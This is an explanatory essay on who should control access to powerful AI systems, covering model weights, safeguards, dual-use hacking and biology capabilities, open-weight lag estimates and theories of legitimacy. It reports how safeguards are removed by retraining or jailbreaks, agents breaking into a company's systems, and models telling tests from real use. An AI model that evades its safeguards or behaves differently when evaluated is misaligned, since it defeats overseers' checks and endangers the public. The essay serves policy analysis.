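# Who should control access to powerful AI systems, and whether governments can be trusted with it

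## What access to a powerful AI system means and who grants it

Access to an AI system means being able to use it, and it comes in degrees. Most people use a chatbot through a website or an app. The system stays on a company's computers, and the company can refuse users' requests, monitor what they ask or close their accounts. A few organizations get a version that refuses fewer requests. Some systems are free for anyone to download and run on their own machines. How much access people have largely determines what good or harm they can do with the system.

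### Frontier models, weights and safeguards

The powerful AI systems at issue are general-purpose ones, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The report counts at least 700 million people who use the leading systems every week. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, a definition close to the one in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by RAND, a US research organization. An unchanged model leaves the frontier when better ones appear, so a rule for frontier models needs a further test for which models it covers. President Trump left that test to federal agencies in Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which invites developers to let the US government examine new models before release, according to the Congressional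 Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Most of what a model can do depends on its *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model's answers are good. *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, compares a model's program code to the blueprint of a building and its weights to the furniture, which determines how people use the rooms. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, models that newer ones have long since overtaken. It estimated that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words of text. Someone who obtains a copy of the weights therefore gets the product of that investment and pays only to run it. That person also needs the model's architecture, the structure the numbers fit into, but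 RAND thinks a thief might work it out from the weights.

A company can keep a model's weights, which form a very large file, on a few guarded servers. The know-how behind the model is harder to contain because it also exists in documents, conversations and researchers' heads, as Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. They add that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. So even a company that guards its model's weights perfectly cannot stop others from training a similar model later for less money.

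*Safeguards* are the training, filters and monitoring that make a model refuse or block dangerous requests. Developers train refusals into the weights. Filters are separate programs that check the traffic on the company's servers, and monitoring means keeping records of use and searching them for abuse. Much can depend on the trained refusals. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test made up of requests for advanced hacking work, such as getting around a login. The company's model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of the requests with the filters on and 2.0 percent with them off. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI had trained further to refuse less, completed 95 percent.

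In that test, switching off the filters had almost no effect, while retraining the model changed almost everything. Someone with a copy of the weights can avoid the filters, which run on the company's servers, and can remove the trained refusals with more training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the safeguards on released models as relatively easy to remove.

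### Dual use

A technology is *dual-use* if it has both helpful and harmful applications. The clearest example in current AI is the search for software flaws. In 2026 OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to examine V8, the component of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. They found two unknown flaws that an attacker could combine to corrupt the computer's memory and escape one of V8's protective layers. The researchers checked the result and reported it to Google, which issued a fix. A criminal with the same model could have run the same search and kept the flaws secret, because attackers and defenders do the same work until they use or report what they find.

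Developers have tried to draw a line between finding a flaw and writing an *exploit*, a program that takes advantage of it. With Claude Fable 5.1, a model for the general public, the US developer Anthropic began to allow searches for flaws but kept its block on writing exploits, according to its *Made with Fable 5.1*. The line is useful but imperfect. An attacker can start from a flaw that is already public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos model needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in the core of Windows, which puts anyone slow to install the repair at risk. Defenders also want exploits, because an exploit proves that a flaw is real and shows how much damage it could do. Many of them have met high refusal rates from frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new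 model* (2026), as developers try to keep the same abilities from criminals.

AI abilities in biology can also be used for both helpful and harmful purposes. Anthropic tested whether its models could predict how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Such predictions are a step in designing gene therapies, but Anthropic warned that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

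A developer often cannot tell from a request who sent it or why. To serve defenders and refuse attackers, the developer has to know something about the person asking, so deciding what a model may do becomes a matter of deciding who may use it. A *dangerous capability* is something a model can do that would let its user cause mass harm. *Authorized access* is permission to use such a capability, which whoever controls the model gives to some people and withholds from others.

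### Levels of access

A copy of the weights gives its holder the most power. The holder can run the model without anyone watching, strip out the safeguards, train it for new purposes and pass it on. Nobody can reliably take this access back. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies of a model once the public has it.

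Licenses give developers little control over model weights after release. Meta released the weights of its Llama models under terms that list forbidden uses and require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request a separate license. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the alleged military use of Llama models, in breach of those terms, as evidence that legal protections offer little practical security once weights are released. As a middle way, the paper proposes that developers let only credentialed researchers download certain weights, as the UK Biobank does with medical data. This would reduce the number of people who could leak the weights, but it would not help after a leak.

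The next level of access is use of the model without safeguards, on computers that someone else controls. The user can ask for anything the model is able to do, including attacks, but cannot copy the model or retrain it at will, and the operator can keep records and end the access. Outsiders seldom get this much access. Axios described OpenAI in June 2026 as giving "unrestricted access" to vetted security researchers and to government and corporate partners, but this probably meant much less restricted access, since OpenAI states on its help page that some safeguards can still apply even in its highest tier.

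An operator who cuts off a user stops only new requests. The user keeps the software flaws the model has already found and the exploits it has written. A user can also collect a model's answers in bulk and train a competing model on them, a practice known as *distillation*. Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts to do this, and it worries that the imitators could release what they extract without adequate safeguards.

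With vetted access, the operator relaxes some safeguards for people it has checked. The main programs are Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. Vetted users and ordinary customers often use the same model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, for example, the restricted Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 differ only in their safeguards. The operator can also relax safeguards one field at a time, so that a biologist gets help with viruses but not with hacking. OpenAI controls its program through identity checks, monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal attestations. Users may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not resell their access. Buying a contract does not guarantee admission. Vetted users have only a permission, which the operator can revoke.

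Everyone else gets the public version. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added filters that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or for distillation, and send them to a weaker model. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, so most customers had nearly the whole model for nearly everything they did. Some may get the rest by bypassing the safeguards. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal *jailbreak*, a method that gets past the safeguards on almost any request, and found none, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic thinks that preventing all jailbreaks is probably impossible and aims to make them slow and costly. An operator can also withdraw the public version from one customer or from all of them, as Anthropic temporarily did to all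 customers in 2026 when it suspended both Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Access for testing before release is hard to rank against other kinds of access, although it gives the least practical use of the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts it into three levels. With "black-box" access, outside evaluators send requests and see the answers, with minimal information about the model. "Grey-box" access adds substantial information and deeper access to the model, and "white-box" access lets evaluators inspect its internal workings. A white-box tester may therefore see more of a model than any customer will, but only for a limited time and in order to report on it. The developer can end the access but cannot erase what the tester has learned. Shallow testing has also become less informative because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models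 now more often distinguish a test from real use. A dangerous capability could therefore go unnoticed until after release.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) uses these distinctions to propose a rule that access should be narrower and more conditional the more capable, autonomous and potentially harmful a model is. Under the proposal, anyone could download a deliberately limited model for learning and use it anonymously, while frontier models would go only to vetted organizations, and their weights would not be publicly downloadable. This last condition matters most, because access can be revoked only if someone other than the user keeps the weights.

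### Owning, holding, gatekeeping and overseeing

"Control" of an AI system can mean at least four things. The *owner* has the legal rights to the model and may sell or license it. The *holder* has the weights or unrestricted use of the model. The *gatekeeper* decides who gets authorized access. The *overseer* reviews the gatekeeper's decisions and can correct them.

Suppose a company builds a model that is very good at finding software flaws and keeps the weights on its own servers. A ministry approves the list of people who may use the model without the usual safeguards, and a court hears complaints about the list. The company is both owner and holder, the ministry is the gatekeeper, and the court oversees the ministry. If the company then copies the weights to a data center that another firm runs, and that firm's engineers have full access to them, the firm becomes a holder too. If the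 company later destroys its own copy, it is only the owner, and each of the four powers belongs to a different body.

It matters which body has which kind of control. A hospital that the ministry has turned down has to go to the court, because the company cannot reverse the decision even if it sympathizes. Without the court, the ministry's refusal would stand even if it had a bad reason or none. An engineer at the data center who copies the file has no right to do so and is not on the ministry's list, but the ministry can no longer control who uses that copy. The company, as owner, can sue the engineer, but winning will not bring the file back. For safety, who holds the weights therefore matters more than who owns them.

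Existing arrangements split these powers. Ownership and use of hardware have long been separate. Nobel and colleagues describe how a small number of firms control the advanced chips while many developers rent time on them. Anthropic owns the Claude models and sells access to them both directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. After Mythos 5 was suspended, Anthropic restored access for a set of US organizations once the US government had approved it. Anthropic still owned the model, but it no longer decided alone who could use it.

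### Candidates for the gatekeeper's role

Developers control access by default because they hold the weights first. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models, according to Bengio and colleagues, who note that most such measures remain voluntary. A single national government could take over control, either by approving users, as in the invented case, or by taking possession of the weights. Several governments could share control and require one another's consent, or they could give it to an international body with its own staff and rules.

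The last possibility is that nobody controls access. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no one can restrict who uses it, and this can happen without anyone choosing it as a policy. Foreign Policy's *AI's Gatekeepers Aren't Prepared for What's Coming* (2023) asked whether AI would be concentrated in a few hands, like nuclear weapons, or spread widely, like smartphones. Both have happened since. Frontier developers keep their best weights to themselves, and Nobel and colleagues cite an estimate from October 2025 that models with published weights trailed the best by about three months on average. Where that gap is short, a gatekeeper who refuses access only delays it, though the delay may still be very valuable if defenders use it to fix their software.

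Control over access raises two questions. The first is which arrangement is safest, meaning which leaves the smallest chance that anyone, including the gatekeeper, uses a dangerous capability to cause mass harm. The second is who has the right to decide, which philosophers call a question of legitimacy. The safest gatekeeper may not be the one with the right to decide. For example, a company might guard its model weights better than any ministry could, even though outsiders did not choose it and cannot remove it.

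## Whether dangerous capabilities should be kept in few hands

The case for restricting access starts from the claim that a capability which could harm very many people is safer with a few users than with hundreds of millions.

1. Some AI capabilities let one person or a small group cause mass harm.
2. Among a very large number of users, a few will want to cause it.
3. Defenders cannot always prevent the harm or repair it in time.
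4. Only a limited number of people should therefore have access to those capabilities.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumptions that someone can enforce the limit and that the people who keep access are no more dangerous than those who lose it. Much of the dispute is about these assumptions.

### Rare attackers and large numbers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, gray ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball. Bostrom attributes this to luck and points out that nobody can un-invent a technology.

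Nick Bostrom's main example in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" is a history in which nuclear weapons were easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Suppose a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, Szilard would have had to tell them why, and every explanation would have spread the secret. A government could have closed the physics departments, but some of the excluded physicists would have guessed the reason, and scientists abroad would have found the same method. No police force could have collected all the world's glass and metal. Sooner or later people would have destroyed cities, out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what would happen.

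Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing crimes in secret, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilization even if they would suffer greatly for it. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for more than a decade. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false. Much smaller harms could also justify restricting access to AI. If one user in a million could shut down a region's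 hospitals, some limit on access would make sense even though civilization would survive.

The more damage an attack does, the harder it can be to carry out and still threaten everyone. Bostrom compares two weapons that would each take five semi-skilled people a year to make. If the weapon is one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably escape. If it is a pathogen that can kill billions from a single release, civilization would probably not last more than a few years, because only one group has to succeed.

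In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that AI could give terrorist groups the expertise they lack. They cite Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had limited expertise but still killed 13 people and injured over 5,000 with sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. They also note that some AI systems without safeguards already score above expert level on many virology benchmarks. These benchmarks mostly test knowledge, but growing and spreading a pathogen also takes materials and laboratory skill, so high scores alone do not show that a novice could do it. A model's answers are easier to turn into an attack in hacking, because the output can itself be working attack code.

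The more people use a powerful AI system, the more likely it is that some of them will want to cause mass harm. If each of *N* people has a small chance *p* of being willing to do it, the expected number of willing people is *N* times *p*. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would be willing and that no punishment would deter them. At a rate of one in a million, the 700 million weekly users of the leading AI systems would include about 700 such people, while 1,000 users chosen at random would have about a one in a thousand chance of including even one. These figures overstate the danger to the extent that willing people lack the patience or the means to act, but even a large error would leave far more willing people in the larger group.

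Access restrictions have to be drastic to make much difference. Nobody knows how many attackers a society could withstand, and Bostrom treats each power of ten as roughly equally likely to contain the limit. Halving the number of willing attackers lowers that number by only 0.3 of a power of ten. If the limit could lie anywhere within three to six powers of ten, halving would prevent disaster in 5 to 10 percent of cases, which matches Bostrom's estimate. He is discussing attempts to change people's motives, but halving the number of people with access would have the same effect. The argument for restricting access is strong only for cuts of about five powers of ten, such as from 700 million users to 7,000.

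Defenders' ability to keep up varies by target. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore propose a test for any dual-use technology. If it helps defenders more than attackers, it should spread freely. If it favors attackers but the harm stays local, they consider the matter debatable. Governments should limit *proliferation*, the spread of a dangerous capability to more holders, only if the technology favors attackers and the harm could become catastrophic.

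By this test, biology is the clearest case for restriction, because a pathogen multiplies by itself while researchers may need years to find a cure, if they find one at all. Software is harder to classify. Chrome's developers update the browser often, so the flaws they find are soon fixed. But operators of power grids and water systems may leave software unrepaired for years or even decades, because the equipment must run without interruption or its manufacturer has gone out of business. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an attack that switches digital thermostats on and off every few minutes until the power surges burn out transformers, which can take years to replace. The same hacking ability may therefore favor the defender of a browser but the attacker of a power grid, and a gatekeeper cannot release it only for use on browsers.

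### The case for open access

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Jeremy Howard (2023) argues against the assumption that people who keep access to powerful AI are less dangerous than those denied it. Howard, who co-founded the research group fast.ai, was responding to a proposal that governments set safety standards for frontier models and perhaps license their development.

He starts from the fact that these models are general-purpose tools, so nobody can guarantee that they will never be used for harm, just as nobody can guarantee it of a computer or a pen. A regulator who insists on a guarantee has to keep the public away from the model itself and allow only a narrow, supervised service. The people who run the service still have the full model. They can retrain it, study its inner workings and use it to build the next one faster than outsiders can, so their lead keeps growing.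 If most people come to read and write through such a system, those who control it can also shape what people believe. Even the government would know less about the models than the companies it is supposed to supervise.

Howard expects everyone who wants power or money to seek access to powerful AI. He predicts that some will steal weights or bribe an employee, and others will train their own model. In 2023 he thought training one would cost about $100 million, which any of the world's 2,000 largest companies could afford. Still others will seek jobs at the developers or at the agency that issues the licenses, which might become the most powerful body in the world. He warns that large differences in power have led to violence and the subjugation of whole societies.

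Two of his claims are in tension. If weights leak as easily as he expects, the gap between insiders and everyone else should soon close. His fear makes most sense for the period before that, when the rich and the ruthless have the full model and the law-abiding public does not. Bostrom's paper also gives the fear some support. It describes technologies that are dangerous because many people can use them, but also technologies that give a few powerful actors good reasons to do terrible things, such as launching a nuclear first strike that would succeed. Actors with ordinary motives could do such things, so reducing the number of holders does not remove the danger.

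Howard is less convincing on how an open world would deal with its rare attackers. He argues that most people are not "Bad Guys" and that, with the full power of AI, they would find and counter threats together, as programmers do with free software such as Linux. But Bostrom already grants that nearly everyone is harmless, and a harmless majority helps only if it can stop the few attackers in time. Free software is a favorable example because one repair can serve every user. Howard would also hold people liable for harmful uses, but this would deter only those who fear punishment.

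His best suggestion is to protect the places where harm would happen. Securing every benchtop DNA printer that could make a pathogen would be a big job, but smaller and less intrusive than restricting the world's computers. Bostrom similarly recommends having a few closely monitored companies provide DNA synthesis as a service. This also restricts access, but to the machine that makes the pathogen rather than the model that helps design it. Hacking has no equivalent bottleneck, because an attacker needs little more than a computer and an internet connection.

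Each side also warns that the other's policy leads to mass surveillance. Howard argues that people could pool their gaming computers over the internet to train a large model, so a government could fully enforce limits on training only by monitoring personal computers. Bostrom argues that once a means of mass destruction is available everywhere, governments can prevent its use only by watching people. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones around the neck, and calculates that it would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output.

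For now, a government that wants to limit AI training can monitor a relatively small number of data centers rather than people's homes. Hendrycks and colleagues report that large data centers hold most of the computing power for AI, and they cite a correlation of over 95 percent between the computing power used to train a model and its benchmark performance. They propose that states track advanced AI chips much as they track enriched uranium. But if the computing power needed for a given level of performance keeps halving about every eight months, reaching that level will take only an eighth as much after two years. Chip controls can restrict each new capability for a while, but they will gradually become less effective at doing so.

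### Defenders first

Howard's claim that defenders need the tools too has some practical support. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, is an *open-weight* model, meaning that anyone can download its weights. A company under attack can run such a model on its own machines without sending data to anyone or applying for permission, which matters when the frontier developers' own models refuse many defensive requests.

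Clem Delangue, head of Hugging Face, says that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, told The Next Web that this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both may be right. An open model can clearly help a defender, but we cannot tell from the Hugging Face case whether openness helps defenders more than attackers.

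Defenders gain the most when they have the tools first. If both sides receive a model on the same day, the attacker has the advantage, because an attacker needs only one flaw and can use it at once, while a defender has to find every flaw that matters, write and test the repairs, and get them installed. *Differential access* means giving defenders a dangerous capability before the public gets it, so that much of this work is done by the time attackers have it too. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in July 2026, describes this interval as "preparation time" for defenders who can use the best closed models, those whose developers keep the weights private. Bostrom recommends more generally that protective technologies come before the destructive ones they protect against. He adds that when a technology is new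 and hard to use, screening the few people who can use it may allow time for other measures.

The policy assumes that a gatekeeper can tell who is a defender. A browser maker is an easy case, because it repairs its own product and every user benefits. A hospital is plainly a defender, but it often cannot repair the software it buys, so giving it the model may achieve little. A volunteer who maintains free code that thousands of companies depend on may have no employer to vouch for her. Some security firms protect clients and also sell tools for breaking into phones. Government cyber agencies may report one flaw to the manufacturer and keep the next for spying. A bank in a rival country defends its customers the same way a domestic bank does.

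Hendrycks and colleagues suggest checking customers' identities, relaxing safeguards for established businesses and for researchers with a legitimate need, and keeping them in place for new anonymous accounts. The rule is practical, but it will tend to favor organizations over individual volunteers. Each additional defender given access might leak or misuse the capability, but those refused will be easier targets when it spreads. Whoever controls access therefore also decides whose systems get repaired first, as companies already do through their programs for vetted users.

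Differential access also depends on getting fixes to users before attackers can learn from them. According to *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 per release, and the exploits needed only one click from the victim. If defenders use a restricted model to find thousands of flaws and publish the fixes before they can deliver them to users, the fixes will help attackers with a weaker model find those flaws.

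### How long restriction can last

A head start lasts no longer than it takes someone to publish the weights of an equally capable model. Several groups have tried to measure this delay.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the best models by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and it counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. Under a stricter test, which required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag was six months. In October 2025 Epoch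 AI had estimated an average lag of three months.

Epoch AI thinks the true gap between open-weight and closed models may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. The leading companies also do not always release their best models. Even a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that, on another index, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older but scored 51 when the best closed model scored 60. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model at its release but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

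In deciding whether to restrict access, how far open-weight models lag in dangerous capabilities matters more than their average lag. AISI tested the hacking abilities of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in two ways. The first was a set of 70 separate tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded beginner could solve to ones that usually require an expert with over ten years of experience. The models had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it.

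The second test was a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 computers. It would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. AISI gives this result less weight because it comes from only a few simulated networks, none with active defenders. Overall, AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for models released from January to September 2025.

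Safeguards barely hindered the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, and the testers asked again. Cost isn't much of an obstacle either. At the developers' listed prices, one full run of the network attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

In the most recent estimate, from October 16, 2026, Epoch AI placed GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its index of hacking ability, 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models. Epoch AI and AISI use different tasks and methods, so the lag has not necessarily grown since AISI's tests. AISI also cautioned that its result does not predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. On present evidence, half a year is a fair working estimate of the lag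 in hacking ability.

Defenders may get more or less time than the measured lag. They get more if a developer lets them use a model before its public release, and less if attackers steal the weights or get around the public version's safeguards. The number of potential attackers also keeps growing after the weights are out. A large open-weight model needs expensive hardware at first, but Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

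Half a year is plenty of time to repair a browser, but replacing a power grid's control software takes far longer, so grid operators would have to use the delay for quicker measures, such as taking old equipment off the internet. For pathogens, a delay of months achieves little unless vaccines or controls on DNA synthesis arrive in the meantime. A continuing policy of restriction would still give defenders a head start with each generation of models, and the latest capabilities would always be in relatively few hands. Keeping each delay short also limits the gap in power that Howard fears, at least where ability depends on the model and not on how many chips its holder can afford to run it on.

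Restriction could last longer if developers stopped publishing the most dangerous weights, since how far open models lag depends on developers' decisions as well as their skill. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on releasing the weights of models with the skills of an expert virologist. The ban would need China's agreement, because Chinese developers make the open-weight models that currently lead in hacking. It would also have to cover open models, which the White House's voluntary reviews reportedly do not. Hendrycks and colleagues aim to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists. They do not expect to keep secrets from rival superpowers, whose spies they consider too capable, so the "few hands" would in practice include several states.

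Even a ban that everyone obeyed would weaken with time. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance kept falling at its past rate, it would shrink by a factor of 1,000 in under seven years, and a model that costs $100 million to train today would then cost about $100,000. Restriction can probably delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by months without an international agreement and perhaps by several years with one.

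## What gives a holder the right to decide

Suppose a gatekeeper refuses to let a hospital use a model that could find flaws in the hospital's software. The hospital has done nothing wrong, its managers are convinced the refusal is a mistake, and they know a vetted security firm that would quietly run the model for them. Whether they should still accept the refusal depends largely on the gatekeeper's *legitimacy*, its right to exercise a power over others.

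In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane divide this right into two parts. They argue that the people who run a legitimate institution are morally justified in making rules and penalizing disobedience, and that those subject to the rules have a moral reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, whether or not they think a particular rule is good. Someone who joins a club and agrees to its rules has such a reason to follow even the silly ones. If the gatekeeper is legitimate, the hospital, though right about the mistake, has a reason to stay away from the security firm.

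Not every refusal needs this kind of backing. A baker who turns a customer away does not rule him, because the customer can buy bread elsewhere. But if one company has the only model that can find certain flaws, its terms of use work much like laws for everyone who needs those flaws repaired. *Legitimacy*, in the Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy, applies the standard to governing organizations of every kind, from states to municipalities, because their directives structure social life. Its examples are public bodies, but the same reason would cover a company that has the only such model.

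### Law, power, skill and popularity

A company may lawfully refuse to sell its model, and a government may lawfully forbid the sale, but legality doesn't settle who has the right to decide, since laws can authorize abuses. Buchanan and Keohane make this point against the view that an international institution is legitimate if states set it up by the proper legal procedure. They argue that many of those states violate their own citizens' rights and so have no legitimacy to give the institution.

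Effective power is easier to recognize than legitimate authority. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, even a thief, can decide who uses that copy. Similarly, a state has what philosophers call *de facto* authority when it claims the right to rule and people go along with it. Thomas Hobbes barely distinguished this from legitimate authority. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains his view, people without a government are in such danger that it is rational for them to submit to a sovereign, which stays legitimate as long as it protects them. Most later philosophers have thought legitimacy requires more than protection.

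Competence alone does not give a holder the right to decide who can use an AI system. A company that guards its model weights well still needs some other basis for that right, just as a surgeon's skill does not entitle her to operate on a patient who has refused.

Popularity is harder to separate from legitimacy, because the sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" to mean something close to popularity. For Weber, a regime is legitimate if the people under it believe that it is. They may believe this because the regime is old, they have faith in its leader, or they trust its legal procedures. This is *perceived legitimacy*. Weber thought that an order people believe in is more stable than one they obey out of self-interest or habit. A gatekeeper can expect more leaks and more favors between friends if defenders think it has no right to decide who gets access.

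But people can believe in a ruler who has no right to rule. Buchanan and Keohane point out that when people argue about whether the World Trade Organization is legitimate, they are not arguing about how many people think it is. Similarly, if 70 percent of respondents to a poll said they trusted their government more than any company to control AI, we would learn what they believed but not whether the government had the right to control it. Their answers would also combine several judgments, since a person can trust a company's engineers to keep the weights safe without thinking that the company should decide who gets them.

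A gatekeeper can be legitimate without being fully just. Buchanan and Keohane argue that people disagree too much about justice to make it the condition for supporting an institution, and that progress toward justice requires working institutions. Critics of a legitimate but flawed gatekeeper should try to reform it, but they may try to replace or ignore an illegitimate one.

### Where the right could come from

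John Locke argued that a government's right to rule comes from consent. In his account, people start out free and equal, each with some authority of their own, which they hand over to a government so that it can secure their rights. If the government loses their consent or violates the natural law it was meant to secure, it loses its legitimacy and they no longer have a duty to obey it. By the same reasoning, whoever controls access to AI holds that power for a purpose and forfeits it by abusing it. A ministry given the power to keep hacking tools from criminals would lose its claim to that power if it used it to cripple opposition newspapers. But unless accepting terms of service counts as consent, hardly anyone has agreed to let an AI developer decide whose software gets repaired.

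Joseph Raz's "service conception" of authority does not depend on consent. In his view, a person is subject to another's authority if she would act better on the reasons that already apply to her by following the other's directives than by relying on her own judgment. For example, a volunteer who maintains free software may want to avoid helping criminals but be unable to tell how long to wait before publishing the details of a flaw, while a national cyber agency can. If she would cause less harm by following the agency's dates, the agency has authority over her on that matter. She should not weigh its instruction against her own guesses, because the instruction replaces them.

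His account explains why expertise can matter to legitimacy, and it also limits the authority that expertise gives. The agency may have authority over publication dates but not over which country's banks deserve protection. The account's weak point is verification, since the volunteer can follow the agency for years without learning whether she has done better by doing so, especially if only the agency knows which attacks took place.

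Democratic accounts start from the fact that people disagree about such questions and that nobody is born with a greater right to settle them. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, Van Buuren's study of whether democracies can control nuclear weapons, uses a definition from the political theorist Josiah Ober. Citizens who delegate power still govern themselves if they can remove their representatives, choose among distinct candidates and learn enough to judge them. Voters need not decide each hospital's access by referendum, but they must have a connection to the official who refuses it. Buchanan and Keohane warn that this connection can become nominal. Each further step of delegation weakens the voters' influence, until an official decides more or less alone.

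Philip Pettit understands freedom as non-domination, which means not living at the mercy of someone else's arbitrary power. On this view, a hospital that gets access to an AI system only because the company's managers are kind is still dominated, since they could change their minds and the hospital could do nothing about it. Pettit therefore wants citizens to be able to contest decisions between elections as well as vote. Van Buuren lists Pettit's means for this, including the separation of powers, public inquiries, ombudsmen and tribunals. Pettit also holds that a state can impose a perfectly just order and still be illegitimate if it imposes it in the wrong way.

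Buchanan and Keohane developed their standard for bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the UN Security Council, which no electorate can vote out. They begin with a strong presumption that such an institution needs the continuing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights. They reject global democracy as a requirement because the world has no shared public debate or political structure to support it. The institution must also keep to its own procedures and goals, and must not persist in serious injustice, above all violations of basic human rights. Finally, there should be no feasible alternative that offers significantly greater benefits.

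The UN's Oil-for-Food Program violated the last condition. It allowed Iraq, then under sanctions, to sell $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies and buy humanitarian goods with the proceeds. More than half of the companies in the program paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates, and the UN bodies in charge did not follow their own oversight procedures. A program that gives vetted users access to a dangerous model could fail in a similar way, because it also creates a valuable permission and a list of approved parties.

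Outsiders often cannot tell whether an institution meets such conditions, so Buchanan and Keohane look at how it handles information. They say it must justify its most important policies publicly and give critics, including those with no official role, the information they need to challenge those policies. Critics must also be able to question whom the institution answers to. *Accountability*, as they define it, requires standards, information about whether the institution meets them, and someone who can penalize failure. But an institution can have all three and still answer to the wrong people. The World Bank has traditionally been highly accountable to its biggest donor countries, but that does not guarantee that it considers the people its decisions affect.

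### Leaving it to experts

Powerful AI is hard to understand and mistakes with it could be disastrous, so leaving decisions about it to experts is appealing. Leaving decisions about nuclear weapons to experts had the same appeal earlier. In 1953 the political scientist Robert Dahl wrote that the political processes of democracy "do not operate effectively with respect to atomic energy policy" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2016). He returned to the subject in his 1985 book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship*, from which he adapted a lecture given in Chile, *Las armas nucleares* (1985).

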